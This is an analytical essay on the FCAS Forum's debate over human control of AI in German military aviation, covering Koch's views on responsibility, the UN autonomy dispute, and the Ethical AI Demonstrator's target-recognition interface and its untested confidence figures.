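Koch takes most of his idea of the responsible soldier from General Wolf von Baudissin, who in the 1950s shaped *Innere Führung*, the code of the citizen in uniform. Under this code, superiors set the goal and subordinates largely choose how to reach it. Baudissin wrote in 1954 that highly mechanised combat would require people at many lower levels to bear responsibility. In 1957 he expected automation to free human intelligence for work that suits human beings. Koch reads this as advice for the age of AI.

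Koch takes the "courage of responsibility" from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, meaning the courage a soldier needs to answer to an outside authority or to his own conscience. He takes from the philosopher Josef Pieper the idea that only the prudent, who see reality as it is, can be brave. By that standard, a soldier who acts on a false picture of the situation is not brave, however much he risks. Koch also borrows Kant's motto *sapere aude*, "have the courage to use your own intellect", and directs it at anyone tempted to accept a machine's suggestion without thinking. He would like the armed forces to reconsider the recruits' oath in the spirit of the Hippocratic oath.

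This tradition is German and strongly Christian, which worries Koch. He notes that more than half of the German armed forces now belong to no denomination, and asks whether Baudissin's assumptions still hold. He suggests that other religions may have led other countries to similar conclusions. Only experiments can show whether moral education would make a tired operator overrule a machine that reports high confidence.

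### Must a human always be in the loop?

Koch's most contested claim is that responsible control does not always require a person in the loop. In the essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he objects to official documents which demand that operators of uncrewed aircraft be able to intervene "at all times", calling the wording "misleading" and asking for something more specific. The 2022 paper treats "accountable responsibility" as the more fundamental idea. It argues that fully automated weapons "may well be justifiable, even necessary in certain situations", if the design guarantees that a distinct person is always responsible. Koch (2024) writes that machines must make some combat decisions automatically. People outside the cockpit would take responsibility in advance for the system's design and use, and the operator could still overrule it.

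Koch's example in the interview is a frigate under attack from sea skimmers, missiles that fly just above the water. The crew sees them so late that the ship's systems have to rate the threats and assign weapons by themselves. Other people have already set the systems' parameters, but the commander still decides whether to switch the systems on, and would not do so when arriving in Kiel during its maritime festival.

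The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case because the targets are missiles, few harmless objects approach a warship in that way, and the commander knows the surroundings when he switches the system on. Koch's 2024 essay also covers loitering munitions, which can wait for hours until they detect a target. If one waits above a road, civilians may arrive long after the commander has made his decision. Koch points out that armed forces have long used fire-and-forget missiles, and that smarter weapons might harm fewer bystanders. That is a good reason to improve such missiles, but it does not show that the commander's earlier decision is enough for responsible control.

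The Forum has publicly promised something stricter, which Marischka quotes as fully guaranteeing responsible human control "at every moment and under all circumstances". Koch's position meets this promise only if control is read broadly, as his earlier writing with Keisinger already required. His essay for the Böll Foundation also reports a basic consensus in Germany and its partner nations that a human must make the final decision to use armed force, but on the frigate that decision comes before anyone has seen a missile.

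### The dispute at the United Nations

The interviewer told Koch and Rieks that the International Committee of the Red Cross defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human intervention. The frigate's automatic defences fit that definition. Koch called autonomy "an unfortunate term" and asked whether a coffee machine is autonomous because it makes coffee unaided. Rieks counted only 100 per cent automation as autonomy and called 98 per cent "just highly automated".

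In June 2021, Germany and France proposed a two-tier rule to the government experts who meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The FCAS Forum (2021) summarised the proposal in its October minutes. States would renounce lethal weapons that operate "completely outside a human chain of command and control". They could have other lethal weapons with autonomous functions if they complied with international law, preserved human responsibility, kept "appropriate/sufficient human control" and adopted safeguards against the risks. France's defence ethics committee had recommended a similar division in April. The convention's 125 member states decide by consensus, and their positions ranged from no further rules to a binding ban.

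The frigate passes the first test because a commander activates its defences. Almost any weapon that an army uses deliberately would also pass, so the proposal's practical effect depends on what "sufficient" control means. Koch said people can interpret "meaningful human control" as flexibly as any legal term. Rieks welcomed the phrase partly because it steers the debate away from a ban. Their comments give some support to Marischka's complaint that the group favours a broad definition of control and a narrow definition of autonomous weapons.

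### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed Koch's emphasis more than his conclusions. Two months earlier, he had already written that democracies must be able "to fight at machine speed" and defended fully automated weapons. In September 2022, he told German lawyers that the public, too, now had to understand the possibilities and risks of military AI, and asked what would happen when the shock wore off.

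The war then led him to write more about people. In *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the closing essay of the Adenauer Foundation anthology, Koch considers it too early to draw final lessons, except perhaps that a force's worth in battle depends on more than what can be counted and measured. It also depends on whether people know what they are fighting for and can defend themselves with fewer but technically adequate weapons. He also writes that AI becomes dangerous only through "natural stupidity", meaning people's refusal to take responsibility. This is too reassuring, since his own list of weaknesses includes faulty sensors and hostile interference, which can mislead careful people too.

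Koch's 2024 essay starts from "soldierly dignity", which includes the dignity of the opponent. He recalls that even during the Cold War, German military documents referred to "opponents" to fight, not "enemies" to destroy, and he is troubled by attitudes in current wars. He asks soldiers to obey the law, accomplish the mission and act virtuously, and links these demands to Kant, consequentialism and Aristotle. The demands can conflict, for example when a mission endangers civilians.

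Koch thinks drones may help preserve dignity, because soldiers who rarely meet their opponents are unlikely to become a "mob of war". Distance may well prevent the rage of close combat, but an operator can also come to see a human being as a mark on a screen, which also violates dignity.

### Does acting ethically require superior technology?

Koch said in the interview that anyone who does without superior technologies gives up the ability to act in an ethically responsible way. This argument assumes that opponents will use AI and become faster, that a defender has a moral duty to succeed as well as to obey the law, and that better sensors and software help soldiers recognise civilians and aim precisely. In his 2024 essay, Koch also argues that engineers can build automated drones that pose a considerably lower risk to noncombatants and soldiers than alternative weapons.

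Rieks agreed, and argued that people need AI to stay in the loop because they could not keep up with a fast opponent unaided. If Germany banned it, he said, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely and would "lose every conflict". He also said that others will blame operators for trusting the AI if it is wrong and for ignoring it if it is right. He wants the AI to indicate how certain it is, and the human to be free to override it at any time.

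Rieks's examples show that overriding automation is not always wise. In 2009 an airline pilot saved his passengers by landing on the Hudson River, which Rieks thinks the automation would almost certainly have rejected. But he also cited the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen. In his account, their anti-collision systems would have prevented it if an air traffic controller had not intervened. He said that aviation now gives automation priority over people when there is doubt.

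Koch's premises show at most that superior technology can make it easier to act well, since an army can spare civilians or ignore them whatever its strength. Koch admitted in the same answer that he had long expected algorithms to lift the fog of war and allow surgical precision, but that the transparent battlefield in Ukraine had proved lethal. His earlier remark about "adequate" weapons also sets a lower standard than superiority.

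The premise about precision is disputed too. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller expects the accuracy of autonomous weapons to improve compliance with the law of war. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo replies that armed forces mainly combine people with AI, so it makes little sense to picture military AI as a single automated weapon competing with humans. Koch himself wants people and AI to work together, so to support his claim he would need to know how often operators attack the wrong target when they use AI and when they don't.

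### Can the decision-maker disappear?

Bishop Overbeck warns that a human decision-maker could disappear behind an autonomous system. Someone may formally decide but do little more than approve what the machine offers. Koch also warns, in his essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, that "uncritical acceptance" can end in a refusal to bear any responsibility. He relies on reflective assistance and training to prevent this.

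There may be too little time for either to work. Marischka cites Forum members who thought 30 seconds for a decision was unrealistic in an aircraft and three to five seconds more likely. Hardly anyone could enlarge an image, compare the sensors and check the rules in five seconds. Koch proposes that people do much of the moral thinking beforehand, by setting the system's parameters and practising dilemmas in a simulation, but this puts more of the responsibility on people who will never see the target.

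Susanne Beck and Schirin Barlag, in *Humanity in War*, doubt that engineers can program a weapon for every situation. The weapon would have to distinguish an incapacitated soldier, whom the law protects, from one who is still fighting. They add that criminal responsibility is at least as relevant a question when a human remains in the loop of a partly automated weapon. Koch's rule ensures that a court can find someone to question, but it does not ensure that punishing an operator would be fair if they had only five seconds to contradict a machine that reported high confidence.

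## What did the Ethical AI Demonstrator test, and what did it reveal?

The Ethical AI Demonstrator, a vehicle-recognition simulation that Airbus and its partners began building in 2021, was the Forum's only attempt to implement its ideas in working software. It gave the members something concrete to argue about, and they soon found problems with time, percentages and law. The developers have published no measurements, so it is still unknown whether people decide better with such a system.

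### The mission

The user plays the sensor operator of a drone that flies ahead of an attack. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), the slides for the October 2021 meeting, places the scenario near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where an air force wants to destroy an enemy electricity substation. Russian-made SA-22 vehicles protect the substation. Each is a heavy four-axle truck with a radar, 12 missiles and two double-barrelled cannons. Its crew needs about five minutes to make it ready to fire, and then only four to six seconds to launch a missile after acquiring a target.

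From above, an SA-22 looks much like an ordinary truck. Many civilian trucks and many of the attacker's own trucks have the same shape, and the crew may hide the weapons under a tarpaulin. The chassis is not a reliable way to identify it either, since the United Arab Emirates mounts the SA-22 on German trucks.

The situation also changes while the user watches. Two batteries guard the substation, two more drive in from the north and south, and a passing convoy distracts from the northern arrivals. The user has to assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down.

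### What the user sees

On the sketched screen, boxes mark four vehicles, with confidence levels of 62, 65, 70 and 83 per cent. Clicking on the last one opens an enlarged picture labelled "SA22 (83%)", with a radar and a cannon marked. Below the picture, one line shows a check against the rules of engagement, and another shows signals intelligence, meaning radio and radar emissions that a receiver has picked up. The user can then confirm or reject the identification, or choose "review" or "investigate" to ask for more information.

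An earlier sketch with the same title, the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (April 2021), had offered the options "engage", "ignore" and "review". With the new buttons, the user decides what a vehicle is instead of whether to attack it. That task is easier to defend, but in a real targeting cycle somebody would still use the answer to choose a target.

Koch wanted the screen to allow "meaningful authorization", in which soldiers weigh a recommendation themselves instead of confirming it because they trust the software. His 2022 design made the detailed checks optional. It also had users do the same task with and without AI, under stress as realistic as possible, so the results could be compared.

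*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes what the team built. The video comes from the simulator Airbus uses to train pilots. An Airbus program for automatic target recognition uses a neural network to pick out features of each image and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to sort the objects. Other software steadies the tracks and locates each vehicle on the map.

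Airbus supplied the recognition program as a black box, so the team needed a way to explain its answers without looking inside. They chose LIME, a widely used method from explainable AI, the field that tries to show what led a model to its answer. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, typically with patches hidden, and records how the program's answer changes. It then fits a simple model to those changes and colours the patches that mattered most. The user looks at the resulting heatmap before confirming the detection, rejecting it or marking it for further investigation.

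In the version Osswald and colleagues describe, the user judges an image with the help of a label and a heatmap, which is much less than Koch had planned. They mention no rules-of-engagement check, signals intelligence or time limit.

### What a heatmap explains

A heatmap can show the operator that the program identified a launcher for a bad reason. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on grass, the program might have learned to associate grass with launchers, and the heatmap would highlight the meadow beside the truck. The FCAS Forum raised this problem in its April slides, asking whether the most important features cause the result or merely correlate with it.

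The heatmap is much less useful for confirming a good reason. The technology researchers Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, ask how an operator can know that a marked detail is a radar, or that it belongs to an SA-22 rather than another military vehicle. They were criticising the 2021 sketch, which named the details. The finished heatmap only colours them, so the criticism applies to it more strongly.

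They add that even open code and training data might not make the output understandable to soldiers, who are seldom computer scientists. This sets the standard too high, since people use many instruments they could not explain. An operator mainly needs to know when the program tends to be wrong. A participant in the October 2021 meeting similarly said that users need not know the details if they can predict what the system will do. In *Information Fusion for Defence* (2024), Koch also hopes at most to turn the black box grey rather than make it fully transparent.

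### Thirty seconds or five

The first sketch of the demonstrator gave the operator 30 seconds. Some Forum members thought this unrealistic and expected three to five seconds, about as long as an SA-22 needs to launch a missile at the aircraft. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes of April 2021, others replied that a well-designed system should gain time for the operator by processing data early, and that flying would no longer be the crew's main task in FCAS.

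Moving the user from the cockpit to the drone's controls reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. Hälterlein and Weber argue that users who check most of the vehicles lose most of the speed the AI was meant to provide, while users who skip the checks have to trust the AI. An operator could instead let the software sort the hundreds of images and look closely only at the doubtful cases. To find those cases, though, the operator needs to know what the percentages mean.

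### Why 83 per cent needs context

Nobody at the October 2021 meeting could say what a given percentage permits an operator to do. The FCAS Forum's minutes record the legal view that rules of engagement will never set a clear percentage, and that the person who acts has to be sure and is legally responsible. Someone replied that, from an operator's point of view, every such choice rests on probability anyway, because fog and stress leave nobody certain. Participants also noticed that 80 per cent sounds high to some people and low to others.

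A simple calculation shows a further problem. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the project. Suppose the drone films 1,000 similar trucks, of which 50 are military launchers and 950 are civilian lorries. The software flags 95 per cent of the launchers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the lorries. On average, this gives:

| | Launchers | Civilian lorries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
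| Flagged | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 902.5 | 905 |
| All trucks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only half of the flags are right, although the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of truck correctly. There are so many more lorries than launchers that the software wrongly flags as many lorries as it correctly flags launchers. If 500 of the 1,000 trucks were launchers, 95 per cent of the flags would be right. With only ten launchers, about 16 per cent would be right.

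The same reasoning applies to the percentage on the screen. Suppose the developers trained the program on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, and that 83 per cent was an accurate figure for that mixture. An image with that score is then 83/17, or about 4.9, times as likely to come from a launcher as from a lorry. On the road in the example, the odds of a launcher before anyone looks are 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 4.9 gives about 0.26 to 1, so the probability that the truck is a launcher is only roughly 20 per cent, even though the picture and the program are the same. Osswald and colleagues do not report what mixture Airbus used or whether anyone checked the percentages against the truth.

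A second sensor helps much more than a second look at the same picture. Suppose a receiver detects radar emissions from 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly reports them for 5 per cent of the lorries, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. Of the 95 flagged trucks, the receiver would confirm about 43 launchers and two lorries, so about 95 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. The heatmap cannot provide an independent check because it comes from the same image as the flag. A launcher crew can also defeat the receiver by switching off the radar.

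### An opponent who hides

In April 2021 one participant pointed out that an enemy could simply pull a coloured tarpaulin over the truck, and expected the next generation of such vehicles to carry countermeasures against AI. The designers answered that they were considering signals intelligence as a second source, and that the two sides would keep reacting to each other. In October 2022 the FCAS Forum again noted that clever camouflage can deceive automatic target recognition.

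Camouflage also makes any published accuracy figure less reliable, since an enemy will look for whatever the model handles worst. In the example above, tarpaulins might cut the share of launchers that the software flags from 95 to 50 per cent. It would still wrongly flag just as many civilian lorries, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

### "What is precisely the ethical challenge?"

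In October 2021 someone asked the designers this question, and also asked why AI was the right tool and how well a force could do the job without it. The minutes contain no clear answer to the question about ethics. The designers did say they had discussed the example with the German Air Force, which thought it "hopeless" to recognise the target without AI.

Another participant came close to an answer by separating classification from discrimination. Classifying a truck means identifying its type. Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, means telling lawful targets from the people and objects the law protects. The designers conceded that their AI helped only with classification and that discrimination was harder. The group decided to specify the issue further and wondered, for instance, whether a system could recognize when a person was taking part in the fighting.

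A working SA-22 with an enemy crew is plainly a military object, so distinction is easy. Even after the user identifies it correctly, harder questions remain, such as whether the crew is surrendering or a family is sheltering in the farmhouse next to it. The mission's purpose also raises a question, because a substation may supply a hospital as well as an army. The demonstrator's user never has to consider that question, though it may matter more to civilians than any mistake about a truck.

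Koch wanted the scenarios to lead users into dilemmas. In July 2024 he wrote that the project had so far examined only observing and orienting, the steps in which people form a picture of the situation, and had yet to examine deciding and acting. In the interview published that year by Ethics and Armed Forces, he said the group was now studying those later steps by provoking dilemmas and looking for technical ways to defuse them.

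### Which rules can engineers code?

The lawyer Tassilo Singer spoke to the Forum in October 2022 about transferring humanitarian law into AI. Koch's 2022 paper already drew on Singer's comments to describe normative assistance, the functions that check a decision against the rules.

Some rules mainly require facts. For a no-fly zone, for example, a program can compare the aircraft's position with the zone's borders. The ban on attacking civilians is harder, but Koch thinks engineers can translate such a principle into rules a program can apply if they add criteria and thresholds. The system might classify a target as a combatant only above a set probability, and be unable to attack automatically below it. Koch expects this approach to work for a large portion of the tactical rules of engagement. He would start with an assistant that handles the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to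 a person. He also asks for simulations, real-life tests, outside audits and locks against tampering.

Other principles require a value judgement. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but no measurement can determine how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. Koch considers this a problem that engineers cannot solve "from today's point of view".

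For the thresholds, he points to a scale that armed forces already use in their reports:

| Term in the report | Probability |
|---|---|
| Possibly | Below 30% |
| Likely | 30 to 90% |
| Probable | Above 90% |

All four vehicles on the October 2021 screen fall into the middle band, so a rule that required "probable" would have excluded them all. If the rule had accepted "likely" instead, it would have treated 31 per cent the same as 89 per cent. The scale helps soldiers report consistently, but its designers did not make it for deciding whom to attack.

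Koch himself raises the most serious objection, that a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. The law applies to each attack separately. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the protocol sets no numerical limit for doubt. One could still defend a threshold on the grounds that every force makes mistakes and a written number at least forces someone to take responsibility for it. But a commander cannot use an average over 100 attacks to judge whether the doubt about a particular truck is small enough.

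The anthropologist Lucy Suchman rejects the whole approach in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). She argues that engineers cannot turn distinction into code because nobody has a definition of a civilian that a recognition program could use. The protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and leaves it to people on the spot to judge who that is. Suchman first made this case to government experts at the United Nations in 2016. AI now interprets images far better, so her remarks about what machines can recognise are dated, but her legal argument still applies because better cameras and models do not supply the missing definition. Her objection is strongest for people and weakest for a vehicle of a known military type, as in the demonstrator.

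By 2024 Koch sounded more confident than in his paper. He told the interviewer that algorithms could probably already determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and wrote that a system must check the options automatically and instantly. Such a check can cover only the rules that engineers have managed to code. An operator who sees a green tick beside "RoE", as on the sketched screen, could easily think the whole attack has been approved, even though nobody has judged whether it is proportionate.

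### Understanding a rule or conforming to it

The Forum asked in October 2022, and again in March 2023, whether an AI must understand a rule or need only conform to it. A program that never proposes a target within 500 metres of a marked school conforms to a rule without understanding it. If teachers move their pupils to an unmarked barn, the program still conforms, but the children lose their protection. A soldier who knows the rule's purpose would hold fire on seeing them.

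Conformity is therefore enough where the designers have foreseen the situation. In other situations, the system has to detect that its rule no longer fits and hand the case to a person. The members asked how it could do so sensibly when in doubt, but reached no recorded answer. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, one thesis in March 2023 was that politics and ethics should define which decisions an AI may make.

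At both meetings, participants said the American air-defence system Patriot had used automation for 30 years without raising significant issues, while people performed the critical functions. But in the Iraq War, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets, a Tornado from Britain and an F/A-18 from the United States, so the system is not a reassuring example. Hälterlein and Weber cite research by Cummings that attributes the resulting deaths partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports. They also cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that neither training nor explicit instructions to check the output can simply prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

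This evidence counts against Koch's hope that trained users with good explanations will stay critical. But it comes from other systems, and the demonstrator could have shown whether its heatmaps are better at keeping users critical.

### The missing results

The developers had most of what they needed for a test. They scripted the scenario, so they know what every truck really is, and their interface records the user's reactions. They could have planted some false detections and counted how often people confirmed them without AI, with labels only, and with labels and heatmaps. Someone at the October 2021 meeting asked for this kind of evidence on whether the tool lowered the error rate and whether it created new errors.

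Osswald and colleagues report no such figures. They say they built the demonstrator to facilitate discussion, and it met that modest goal. But no user study, error rates for the recognition software, or comparison with unaided operators has followed, so the Air Force's opinion that the task is hopeless without AI remains untested.

Koch and Grohs presented version 2.0 in March 2023 and showed a proposal to embed it in a laboratory where the German Air Force could give feedback. No feedback has appeared in public. Koch later called the demonstrator a "Requirement Definator" for the air force, researchers and industry, but the group has not published the resulting requirements.

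Good results would also have had limits. Suchman cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued during the 1980s dispute over American missile defence that tests in a simulation can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the conditions of a real war. A simulation of trucks on a road leaves out whatever its designers did not think of, and a user at a web browser risks nothing by taking another ten seconds.

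Fraunhofer has continued the work under another name. Its *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* describes a research area that aims at "ethical and legal compliance by design" and builds on insights from earlier air combat projects. It does not mention the demonstrator or any of its results.
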